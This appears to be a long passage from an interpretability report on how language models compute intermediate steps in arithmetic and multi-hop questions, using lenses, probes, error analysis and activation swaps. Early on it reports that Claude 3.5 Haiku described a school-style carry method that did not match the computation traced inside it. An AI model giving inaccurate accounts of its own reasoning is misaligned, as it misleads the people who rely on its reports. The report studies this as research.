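Sometimes the steps of a calculation have no single order, because the model does several of them at once. Researchers who traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier Anthropic model, found two main routes running in parallel. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the answer's last digit, 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95.

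When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same two routes as before, so the explanation did not accurately describe how the model had added the numbers. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. The tracing method shows only part of the computation, so it can't rule out a carrying step, but nothing in the trace required one.

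Gurnee and colleagues describe a component that could join two such routes. It responds to numbers that end in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. Only numbers ending in 95 fit both descriptions well. The component's output raises the scores of those numbers and lowers the scores of competing answers.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each favour some answers. For example, one neuron in layer 30 raises the scores of "5", "05" and "005", and the paper classifies it as responding to results between 4 and 6. For 36 + 59, one rule might favour everything from 90 to 99 and another everything that ends in 5. Only 95 fits both, and the model could apply the rules in any order.

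*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a more geometrical account. It found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a straight line with positions around circles, and add them by what it calls the "Clock" algorithm. On a circle that repeats every *T* numbers, the number *a* sits at the angle

angle = 360° × *a* / *T*

and adding two numbers means adding their angles. On a circle with *T* = 10, 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, or halfway round. Halfway round a circle of ten is 5, the last digit of the answer. On a circle with *T* = 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95. The model can work on both circles at once.

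The three accounts are more similar than they seem, since a rule for "ends in 5" could work by reading a position on the circle of ten. But they all describe a single addition. They are evidence against the idea that a model adds the ones, carries and then adds the tens. They do not show that a model can skip computing 21 in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, because it could compute 21 by parallel routes and then double it.

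Partial results held in separate places make early readings harder to interpret. A model that has "about 20" in one place and "ends in 1" in another has most of what it needs for 21, but a lens may not show "21" until a later layer joins them. A rough total could also look like a step, so a lens showing 92 and then 95 would not mean that the model had added 3 to 92.

A decoded value may not be the copy the model uses in its calculation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated (4 + 5) × 3, the components that respond to 4 + 5 pushed it towards saying "9" and also supplied the 9 to the multiplication. A lens that reads what a model is disposed to say could detect the push towards "9". This would show that the model had added 4 and 5, but not when it used the result.

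### When sub-answers become readable in written reasoning

A model that can write its reasoning may not work out the intermediate steps until it writes them. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this in nine open models on problems with single-digit values, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After seeing worked examples with the steps written out, the models got nearly all the problems right. The researchers trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable, and tested each probe on sums outside its training set.

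In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe at any position before the written reasoning began found B 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. Once the model was writing, the best probes found both at least 97% of the time. The other eight models showed a similar pattern. A value typically became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it.

Another set of problems included a value that was not needed for the answer, such as C = 4 + 5. Before the written reasoning, the probes decoded C correctly 43.7% of the time and B, which was needed, 47.7% of the time. During the reasoning, accuracy rose to 100% for B but never passed 24% for C. The early result for B is therefore poor evidence that the model had begun to solve the problem, because the probes decoded an irrelevant sum almost as often.

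The order in which values become readable during the reasoning is not very informative, because the models were given worked examples that put B before A. A value that becomes readable just before the model writes it may also be only the model's prediction of the next word. Kudo and colleagues therefore replaced blocks of activations with those from a different problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing activations in the written reasoning often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing those in the problem statement had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the most recent equation that contained the information it needed.

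Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning is faithful to the final answer in this setting. However, the activations do not always determine what the model writes. When Llama 3.2-3B wrote the wrong value, the correct one had often been readable from its activations a few tokens earlier.

These results are compatible with the Opus readings. Kudo's models could write each step and then read it back, so they had little need to calculate in advance, whereas Opus had to produce 49 immediately after the equals sign.

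### When order is evidence

Even the correct order can appear when a step plays no part in the answer. Suppose a model solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by doubling 4 and 17 separately, but also adds them out of habit. If each operation takes one stage, the values appear as follows:

| Stage | Adding first | Doubling first, with 21 as a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 8, 34 and 21 |
| 2 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 49 | 49 |

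A decoder that looks only for 21, 42 and 49 finds them in the same order in both columns. The second column doesn't use 21, but 21 still comes first because it takes one operation to compute, while 42 takes two by either method. Looking for 8 and 34 as well would help distinguish the columns, as would changing 21 at each layer, the method used in the appendix. Changing 21 would have no effect on the answer in the second column, so the effect at 71% is better evidence than the order of the readings.

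Another check is to remove the brackets. In 4 + 17 × 2 + 7, the model should multiply first, so the steps are 34, 38 and 45. If 21 still reached the top of the lens at around 71%, the model would probably be adding 4 and 17 even though the calculation doesn't require that sum. If 34 appeared there instead, the readings would reflect the structure of the problem, though this wouldn't prove that the model used 34.

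The wrong order is not conclusive either, because a value can become readable long after the model computes it. When Gurnee and colleagues traced the original sum through Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21 appeared already computed, with no visible contribution from 4. Changing the lens's representation of 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer. The model must have used both numbers to get 49, so it probably did the first addition in a part of its activations that the lens does not read.

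If this delay differs between steps, it can reverse their order. Suppose a model computes 21 at 50% of its depth and 42 at 60%, but the lens can't read the 21 until 70%. The lens would then show 42 first, even though the model doubled the 21 to get it. Researchers can check the decoder on problems where they know when the model has each value, for instance because both values are in the prompt. If the decoder reads both equally early there, a reversed order is stronger evidence against a step.

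Order is most useful when researchers predict how it will change. The min model was a good test because, under it, each extra count should add time. Similarly, if a language model works through operations in sequence, adding another should push the answer to a later layer or force the earlier steps to start sooner. Because the model has a fixed number of layers, it should start to get answers wrong once a chain of operations needs more layers than that.

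## What a model's accuracy and errors say about its intermediate steps

If a model solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 step by step and gets the first step wrong, the mistake should carry through to its answer. Suppose the decoder shows 22 when the correct sum is 21. A model that uses the 22 should print 51, which is 22 × 2 + 7. If it prints 49, either the model did not use the 22 or the decoder misread the activations. This is probably the strongest test that leaves the activations unchanged, because it predicts a particular wrong answer, not just a mistake.

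### Whether a wrong step leads to the matching wrong answer

To run the test, a researcher gives a model many problems of the form (*a* + *b*) × 2 + 7 and keeps the trials on which the decoded sum, ŝ, is wrong. If *y* is the answer the model prints, then

match rate = (number of these trials with *y* = 2ŝ + 7) / (number of these trials)

Some matches will be coincidences, because arithmetic errors tend to follow patterns. Suppose the correct sum is 21, but the decoder shows 20 on half of the trials and 22 on the other half, while the model prints 47 on half of the trials and 51 on the other half. About half of the trials will then match even if the two errors are unrelated.

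Researchers can measure this baseline by shuffling the decoded values. They pair each answer with the ŝ from a different trial that has the same correct sum, and count the matches again. For example, they might pair the answer from a trial with 4 + 17 with the ŝ from a trial with 8 + 13. A match rate of 55% would be strong evidence of a connection if the shuffled rate were 5%, but almost no evidence if the shuffled rate were 50%.

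The match rate can be well below 100% even if the model always uses the step. Suppose 40 of 100 wrong readings are the decoder's mistakes, and the other 60 accurately show sums the model got wrong. If the model completes the remaining steps correctly 90% of the time, only 54 trials will match. So a low match rate is weaker evidence against a step than a high match rate is for it.

A high match rate can also have other explanations. A probe that infers the sum from the answer will match every time, so researchers should vary the multiplier and the final addend, and decode the sum at a layer where the answer is not yet readable. The model may also have misread the problem. If it reads the 4 as a 5, adding first gives a sum of 22 and an answer of 51, but doubling the numbers separately also gives 10 + 34 + 7 = 51. The 22 could therefore match the answer even if the model didn't use it, so researchers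 should check that the model has represented the original numbers correctly.

No published study seems to have run this test on a model's own mistakes. One obstacle is that accurate models make few mistakes. A model that gets 98% of problems right gives only 20 wrong answers in 1,000, and the decoded sum may be correct on many of those. Several studies come close, by analysing wrong answers or by decoding activations on problems the model got wrong.

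### Patterns in wrong sums

Patterns in a model's wrong answers can hint at the method it used. Levy and Geva (2024) gave 5,000 sums of seven numbers to Llama 3 8B in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one incorrect digit, and it was often not the last one. For a sum that comes to 833, such a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 834.

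Levy and Geva concluded from these errors that Llama 3 8B internally represents each digit separately. If the model stored a number as a single quantity and got it slightly wrong, one would expect different errors. The model also has a separate token for every number up to 999, so it did not make these errors by writing the answer one digit at a time.

Such errors make doubling an awkward choice for testing intermediate steps. If a model answers 59 instead of 49, it may have got the tens digit of the answer wrong, or it may have used 26 as the sum, since 2 × 26 + 7 = 59. A multiplier of 3 helps separate these cases. The correct answer to (4 + 17) × 3 + 7 is 70, and any whole-number error in the sum changes it by a multiple of 3, so it can't produce 80, which is off by 10. If far more than a third of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 3, the mistakes would probably have occurred before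 the multiplication. This check needs no decoder, but it can't distinguish adding wrongly from misreading the 4 as a 5.

Errors in longer sums can look much like slips in school arithmetic. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways, so that 555555 + 123456 becomes 5555550 + 123456. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10.

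Misalignment probably comes more from reading the numbers than from adding them. GPT-5 reads long numbers in groups of three digits, and it was more accurate when their length was a multiple of three. Close carries seemed to fail largely independently of one another. If each fails with probability *p*, the chance that none fail in a sum with *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 82% when *p* = 1% and *n* = 20.

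The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to allow for a carry before it has written any of the digits that produce it. A rough estimate of the total, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59, would fail most often where the digits add up to just under or just over 10, so a carry error there does not show that the model carries digits as a child would.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found evidence for such an estimate in Qwen3-4B, which they asked to add three ten-digit numbers. They calculated how close each column was to receiving a carry:

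Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1,000 + …

where *r*₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, *r*₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. If those sums are 14 and 11, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. The model made most of its off-by-one errors when Φ was close to a whole number, such as 0.98 or 1.02, and very few when it was near 1.5. This is the pattern one would expect if the model estimated Φ with a little noise and then rounded it down.

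A carry is an intermediate step, so it should be possible to test whether a wrong carry leads to the matching wrong digit. Wen and colleagues labeled some of the model's carries as wrong, but they inferred those errors from its output. If the model wrote a digit that was one too high, they concluded that it had carried one too many. A wrong carry inferred this way always matches the answer, so it can't be used to test whether the model relied on the carry.

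Another of their experiments allows a rough estimate. The researchers trained probes to read the column sum and the carry separately, worked out which digit these implied, and replaced the model's digit whenever it differed. This corrected 44.4% of the wrong digits and spoiled 5.9% of the right ones. The model had written 86.3% of the digits correctly, so for every 1,000 digits the figures are roughly:

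| | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All digits | 863 | 137 |
| Decoded parts implied the right digit | 812 | 61 |
| Decoded parts implied a wrong digit | 51 | 76 |

When the decoded parts implied a wrong digit, the model wrote that same digit at most 76 times out of 127, or 60%. The true rate may be lower, because the parts sometimes implied a different wrong digit from the one the model wrote. The rate has no shuffled baseline for comparison, and that baseline could be high because most errors are off by one. The probes also read the final layer, where the digit the model is about to write is readable 98.8% of the time, so their carry predictions may rely on that digit. These figures are compatible with the model using the carry, but they don't show that it does.

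### Correct steps beside wrong answers

Researchers more often report the opposite mismatch, in which the decoder can read a correct intermediate value but the model gives a wrong answer. Suppose the decoder shows 21 and the model prints 51. The model may have used the 21 and then made a mistake in a later step, for instance by adding 9 instead of 7. It may have computed 21 without using it, and made a mistake while doubling 4 and 17 separately. The decoder may have added 4 and 17 itself. Or the activations may contain both 21 and 22, with the decoder showing 21 and the model using 22.

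A model's activations can contain both a right and a wrong value at once. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 327 + 471 and trained probes on its activations at the equals sign. One set of probes predicted the first digit of the correct sum, and another predicted the first digit the model would write. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time. The researchers had chosen the problems so that the model got half of them wrong, so a probe that could find only the model's answer would have predicted the correct digit about half the time.

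The probes for the correct digit might still have done the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5, where other probes could already read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. The correct sum became readable only in much later layers, which they took as evidence that the probes were not just adding. But the later layers may store the numbers in a form that is easier for a probe to add. Sun and colleagues think the probes refine "partial, noisy information" about the result, which the model itself may fail to turn into the right answer.

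These were the final answers to single additions, not steps in a longer calculation. The researchers also tried the probes on written reasoning in which each step was an equation, where they detected wrong results with over 80% accuracy. Asking the model to redo the steps the probes flagged corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and made none of the right ones wrong.

A readable sign of an error may have no effect on what the model does. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a simple probe rated a randomly chosen wrong written solution as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one 95% of the time. At the first step, before any error had appeared in the text, it did so 79% of the time. After four kinds of intervention, the paper concluded that this signal helps an observer diagnose errors but does not cause the model's behaviour.

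A probe may also decode a correct step from traces of the question. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) compared prompts that differed in only one token. Changing a single digit left a detectable trace in the activations at the end of the prompt in all four models tested, as did changing an irrelevant number or the name of a colour. An activation can therefore contain information about much of the prompt, and a probe for a computed value may be detecting the numbers that value depends on.

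Merin then returned to the two-step problems that Kudo and colleagues had used, but asked for the answer without written reasoning. A probe at the last token of the prompt decoded the sub-answer correctly up to 58% of the time. To test whether the model carried the sub-answer forward, Merin replaced all the activations at the five positions between the equation for the sub-answer and the token just before the answer. If the replacement activations carried their own sub-answer, the final answer should have changed to match it. It did in only 0.2–0.3% of cases, compared with 88–90% when Merin replaced the activations at one of the original numbers. The experiment did not rule out that the five positions weakly carry the final answer itself. On problems like these, a correct sub-answer alongside a wrong final answer would be very weak evidence of where the model went wrong.

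A decoded value can also differ from the output because the model writes its answer one digit at a time. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) separates the part of an activation that sets the next digit from another part that encodes the number's value. When the researchers replaced the next-digit part with the one from a different number, the model wrote that number's first digit with a probability of 94.7%. Replacing only the value part gave a probability of 14.0%, but it influenced the second digit. The correct number could therefore be decodable when the model writes a wrong first digit, and could still affect the rest of the answer. Researchers should compare a decoded value with the whole answer, not just its first digit.

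*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) is the study that comes closest to locating errors in a chain of steps. The researchers asked two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" (74 + 6 = 80). The models had to answer without written reasoning, but a row of meaningless dots separated the question from the answer. The researchers applied the logit lens to the activations at the dots.

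When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both correct atomic numbers were among the top two decoded numbers on 55% of questions, compared with 34% when it answered correctly. The correct sum was among the top two on 2% of wrong answers, compared with 22% of correct ones. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern. Brauer and colleagues concluded that the models had recalled the two facts but failed to add them.

This is a plausible account, but the missing sum is weaker evidence than it seems. The sum is also the answer, so any decoder that detects the model's upcoming answer will show the sum less often when that answer is wrong. The readable atomic numbers are better evidence, since they suggest that recall did not fail. To test whether the model used them, researchers could look at trials on which the decoder shows a wrong number. If it shows 75 for tungsten, for example, a model that used that number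 should answer 81. The decoder sometimes showed a number that was off by one even when the models answered correctly, so at least some wrong readings are probably the decoder's errors.

### Accuracy on two-hop questions

Accuracy can also be used to test for intermediate steps, by comparing how often a model answers a two-hop question with how often it answers each half. Suppose it gets the first hop right 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time. If the two are independent, and the model answers by taking one hop and then the other, it should get

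0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

or 72% of the combined questions right. If it scores 72%, it is tempting to conclude that it took both hops.

This baseline can mislead because success on one hop may be correlated with success on the other. For example, a model might fail the first hop on 10 of 100 questions and the second hop on 20. A model that combines its facts perfectly could then score anywhere from 70%, if the two sets of failures don't overlap, to 80%, if all 10 are among the 20.

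A model can also reach 72% by, for example, answering 62 questions by taking both hops and another 10 through shortcuts. Some wrong steps also lead to right answers. When asked for the currency of the country where a French city lies, a model that places the city in Germany will still answer "the euro".

A fairer measure is latent composability, which is how often the model answers the combined question correctly when it can answer both halves separately. This excludes failures caused by not knowing a fact, but it still counts correct answers reached by shortcuts. Models fail many questions even when they know every fact involved. Liu and colleagues found that when a model failed a question with several hops, the people and places from the later hops could be decoded from its activations less often. This could happen because the model had not reached those steps, or because the question was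 hard for some other reason.

The evidence for each hop can also differ. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They found substantial evidence that models identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, but only moderate evidence that they then use his identity to find his mother. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

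Yang, Kassner and colleagues later built a dataset called SOCRATES to exclude shortcuts (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, 2025). One example question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The unstated step is 1984, and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model may have often seen her name near "United States" and could answer correctly without finding the year. The researchers removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, and questions that a model could guess or answer from only part of the wording.

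On the remaining questions, latent composability depended heavily on the type of unstated step. The best models reached 80% when that step was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Neither a general ability to combine facts nor a general inability to do so can explain this difference. A single accuracy score over a mixture of questions would hide it, just as average response times hid the mixture of strategies in children's arithmetic.

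Yang and colleagues also found that the unstated step was represented in the activations more often on the types of question where models combined facts well. This correlation supports the idea that models use these steps but doesn't prove it, because countries may simply be easier than years both to represent and to reason about.

Researchers can also prevent shortcuts by inventing facts and teaching them to the model, since no training text can link an invented person to the answer unless the researchers write it. But according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues found that invented facts seem to behave differently from facts learned in pretraining, and that models are much worse at combining them. A failure on invented facts may therefore reflect how the model stored them rather than an inability to do two-hop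 reasoning with facts from pretraining.

### Repeated questions and filler tokens

Greenblatt therefore used real facts but joined them in unusual ways. One question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to connect Tesla with radon. Each type of question also had many possible answers, so a model that always guessed the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time.

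The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. In some tests, Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions right. Every model scored at or near chance on four hops. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler. The Gemini results are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a prompt that discouraged reasoning and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model did some reasoning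 that wasn't returned. These figures all predate the models that AISI tested in December, which may do better.

These scores depend on the facts as well as on the number of hops. When Greenblatt used only better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. In another test, he put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, so the model had to look them up instead of recalling them. With the prompt repeated, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. It can evidently pass a result from one lookup to the next. Recalling facts and passing them on within the same limited number of layers seems to be harder.

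Greenblatt's most useful comparison for studying intermediate steps is between adding two recalled numbers and naming the element whose atomic number is their sum. With the question repeated five times, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when adding numbers such as an age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, but only 7.3% of the time when naming the element. If it had found the sum equally often and then named the element 90% of the time, it would have scored about 77%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but that is unlikely to explain so large a drop. Gemini 3 Pro, with filler, fell from 89% to 36%.

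A model's ability to give a number as an answer does not mean that it can use that number as a step. Similarly, people could perform each operation on an unseen digit but could not chain two of them. The model may compute the sum too late in its layers to do another lookup, as Biran and colleagues suggested for failed two-hop questions. A decoder could then show the correct sum on questions where the model had too few layers left to use it.

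Filler tokens do not remove this limit. Information passes from one position to a later one only as it moves up through the layers, so the longest possible chain of steps is the same with 300 filler tokens as with none. Filler gives the model more positions where it can work in parallel, for example to recall several facts at once. Greenblatt found that models were better at adding several recalled facts, which they can look up in parallel, than at making the same number of sequential hops, although he had expected a larger difference.

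Brauer and colleagues looked at what happens at the filler positions. In one of their tasks, which resembles the sum in this report's running example, the model must find 3da − 79, given that ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. The unstated step is da = 81, and the answer is 164. With filler, accuracy on such problems rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. Filler placed before the question did not help, which is to be expected if the model uses filler to work on a problem it has already read.

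When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the middle value (here 81) was among the top two decoded numbers 82% of the time. The steps appeared at the same relative depths as without filler, but were spread over more positions. In written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This suggests that filler gives the model more room for its usual internal calculation and does not work as a hidden version of written reasoning.

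The researchers also replaced the stored activations at the filler positions with those from a problem that had a different middle value. This changed the model's answer 35% of the time, but only 6% of the answers changed to the one expected from the new value. The filler positions clearly affect the answer, but damage to any useful information could have caused most of the changes. The changes to the expected answer are better evidence that the model uses the middle value, as is that answer's rise from about 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

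### Calculating while holding something else in mind

A second task can also reveal how a model calculates, if the two tasks compete for the same resource. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) proposed asking a model to hold two concepts in mind at once. In people, two demanding tasks interfere because both depend on a system that can handle very little at a time. If a model's intermediate steps depend on a similar system, a second task should disrupt them.

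An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extends the test in which Claude silently did a sum while copying a sentence. In the extended version, Claude had to concentrate on two things at once while copying, such as citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2. The researchers applied the Jacobian lens to the copied words. When the calculation was the only extra task, its result was among the lens's top five words somewhere in the response in 95% of trials. When Claude also had to think about a concept, this fell to 72%.

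The concept and the calculation also tended to appear at different tokens. Where one was in the top ten, the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. Two concepts hardly affected each other: the rate was 46%, compared with 53% in the control. The interference therefore seems to depend on the calculation, not just on handling two things at once.

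The 72% does not measure accuracy, because Claude was copying a sentence and did not have to state the result. Dehaene and Naccache, who seem to refer to this experiment, nevertheless write that the model's performance becomes moderately worse. The lens also ranks words against one another, so "lemon", "orange" and "lime" could push 7 out of the top five without weakening the model's representation of it. This crowding could account for part of the fall from 95% to 72%, but it can't easily explain everything, since two concepts should crowd each other out as well.

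General overload is another explanation. A longer and more complicated instruction may make a model worse at everything, whether or not the tasks share any internal steps. A larger drop in accuracy on longer calculations would not rule this out. If overload makes each operation fail 5% of the time, accuracy on a single operation falls to 95%, but accuracy on three in a row falls to 0.95³, or about 86%.

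A better experiment would compare second tasks that are equally disruptive in general. Researchers could ask the model to remember either a number or a fruit, after checking that both impair an unrelated task, such as spelling, equally. If the number then disrupts arithmetic more than the fruit does, overload is a poor explanation. But the number might interfere with reading the problem or writing the answer rather than with the intermediate result, 21.

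The specific wrong answers would be more informative than accuracy. Suppose the model holds 33 in mind while it solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. If 33 sometimes replaces the intermediate result 4 + 17 = 21, the model should then answer 33 × 2 + 7 = 73. If the model were just overloaded, there would be no reason to expect 73 in particular. Researchers could vary the number held in mind from trial to trial and use the same shuffled baseline to check whether the wrong answers change with it.

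## Changing a decoded step to see whether the answer follows

Researchers can change a decoded step during a forward pass and see whether the answer changes to match. In the running example, replacing 21 with 30 should change the answer from 49 to 67 if the model uses the 21, and leave it at 49 if the 21 is a by-product. This resembles looking for wrong steps with matching wrong answers, except that researchers supply the wrong value instead of waiting for the model to make a mistake.

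Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a decoded word that has no effect to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without influencing it. If the model does use a decoded step, changing that step should change its answer.

### Removing, patching and swapping

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes something from the activations. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents 21, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along it:

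h_new = h − (h · v)v

If the model then stops printing 49, the 21 was probably necessary for that answer. But we can't predict which wrong answer the model will give after ablation, so general damage to the model can look the same as the loss of a step.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. A researcher could run the model on (13 + 17) × 2 + 7, record the activation at some layer, and insert it at the same place in a run on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. If the answer changes from 49 to 67, something in the copied activation is enough to produce the new answer in that setting. This may not be the intermediate sum, 30, because the activation may also contain 13, 60 or 67.

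A swap is a narrower edit that exchanges the representations of two concepts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. As with patching, if the model uses the decoded step, the edit should produce a particular new answer.

A step can be sufficient to change the answer without being necessary for it. Suppose a model computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by two routes, one that adds 4 and 17 first and one that doubles them separately, and prints whichever result has the stronger signal. Removing the 21 would leave the answer at 49 because the second route still produces it, but replacing the 21 with a strong 30 could change the answer to 67. A step can also be necessary without being sufficient. A model may need to represent "arithmetic" to solve the problem, but inserting that representation would not produce any particular number.

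### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8, and the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

For each layer, the lens has a vector for every word in the vocabulary. To swap two words, the researchers put their vectors side by side in a matrix V, measure how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

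c = V⁺h

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here c holds the two amounts, σ swaps them, and V⁺ (the pseudoinverse of V) finds the combination of the two vectors closest to h.

In a small example, let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). They overlap because both are small animals with many legs. If the activation is (5.6, 0.8, 3), it contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", plus a 3 that belongs to neither. The swap removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant":

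(5.6, 0.8, 3) − 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (4, 4, 3)

The 3 stays the same. The pseudoinverse matters because the "spider" and "ant" vectors overlap. Multiplying the activation directly by the "ant" vector would give 4 units of "ant" instead of 1, because it would also count much of the "spider" signal.

Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position, and Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. An edit that merely damaged the model could have produced any wrong answer, not specifically 6. Because a single success could be luck, they repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, each time replacing the true step with a random alternative from the same category.

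The answer that matched the replacement became the model's first choice on 54% of questions for Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 questions, a result of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%, so the gap between Haiku and the two larger models may be due to chance. The results are strong evidence that these models often use the step the lens shows. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut or the lens vector may have been too imprecise.

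### Whether the edit carries the answer

A swap can also succeed because the vector for the step contains some of the answer. If the "ant" vector points partly towards "6", adding it makes the model more likely to output 6, whether or not it looks up how many legs an ant has.

The directions that France and Paris may share, which can mislead a lens, would mislead a swap in the same way. With the same symbols as before (f and g for Frenchness and Germanness, n for "country", k for "capital city"), replacing France with Germany and replacing Paris with Berlin make these changes:

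Country: (g + n) − (f + n) = g − f  
Capital: (g + k) − (f + k) = g − f

The two edits are identical, so changing the country would change the answer to Berlin even in a model that never used the country as a step.

In Sonnet 4.5, as the results on order showed, swapping the step took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer. Nanda adds that in the layers between, where the model has probably not yet computed the answer, swapping the step was much more effective than swapping the answer. If shared directions were the whole explanation, both swaps should work equally well at every depth, so he doubts that shared directions explain the results in Claude. The comparison includes only questions on which the swaps succeeded, so it doesn't explain the other 30%.

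Other swaps in the paper are even harder to explain this way. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" before Claude began the second line. After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The edit could have directly made "light" more likely, but Claude also wrote "morning", which comes before "light" and suits it.

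In another test, Claude saw a series of past choices between A and B that ended in A, read that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping one for the other reversed Claude's choice in both directions. The word "switch" doesn't itself favour B over A, so Claude had to combine the edited strategy with the earlier choices. Nanda has no good alternative explanation for this result.

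Researchers can also apply the same swap to several questions. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China, Claude changed its answer to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, and Asia for the continent. A "China" vector that also encoded "Beijing" would explain only the first change. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the answer matching the swap ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

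Success varied by category. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. It failed mainly where the original word's vector was only weakly active before the edit. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the part of its activations that the lens can read, or that the lens vectors for number words may not match the ones the model uses. A failed swap of "21" in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 would therefore be poor evidence that the model doesn't use 21.

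A more direct precaution is to keep the answer out of the edit. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) did this with a model that reads images as well as text. The researchers showed it national flags and asked questions about each country's capital, so the model had to identify the country, then the capital, then the answer. They excluded words for the final answer when they chose which parts of the representation to change. In 40 such cases, they found that changing the country alone could redirect the answer, and that changing the capital as well gave better control.

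### The part of the representation that matters

The lens vector for a concept may be only one of several directions that can change the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each unstated step without using the lens. For the step "China", they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the steps.

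They split this probe direction in two. One part was the best approximation they could make from 25 lens vectors, and it accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. The other part was everything left over. On 90 two-hop questions, they swapped the steps along each part separately:

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| Original lens vectors | 60% |
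| Lens part of the probe direction | 61% |
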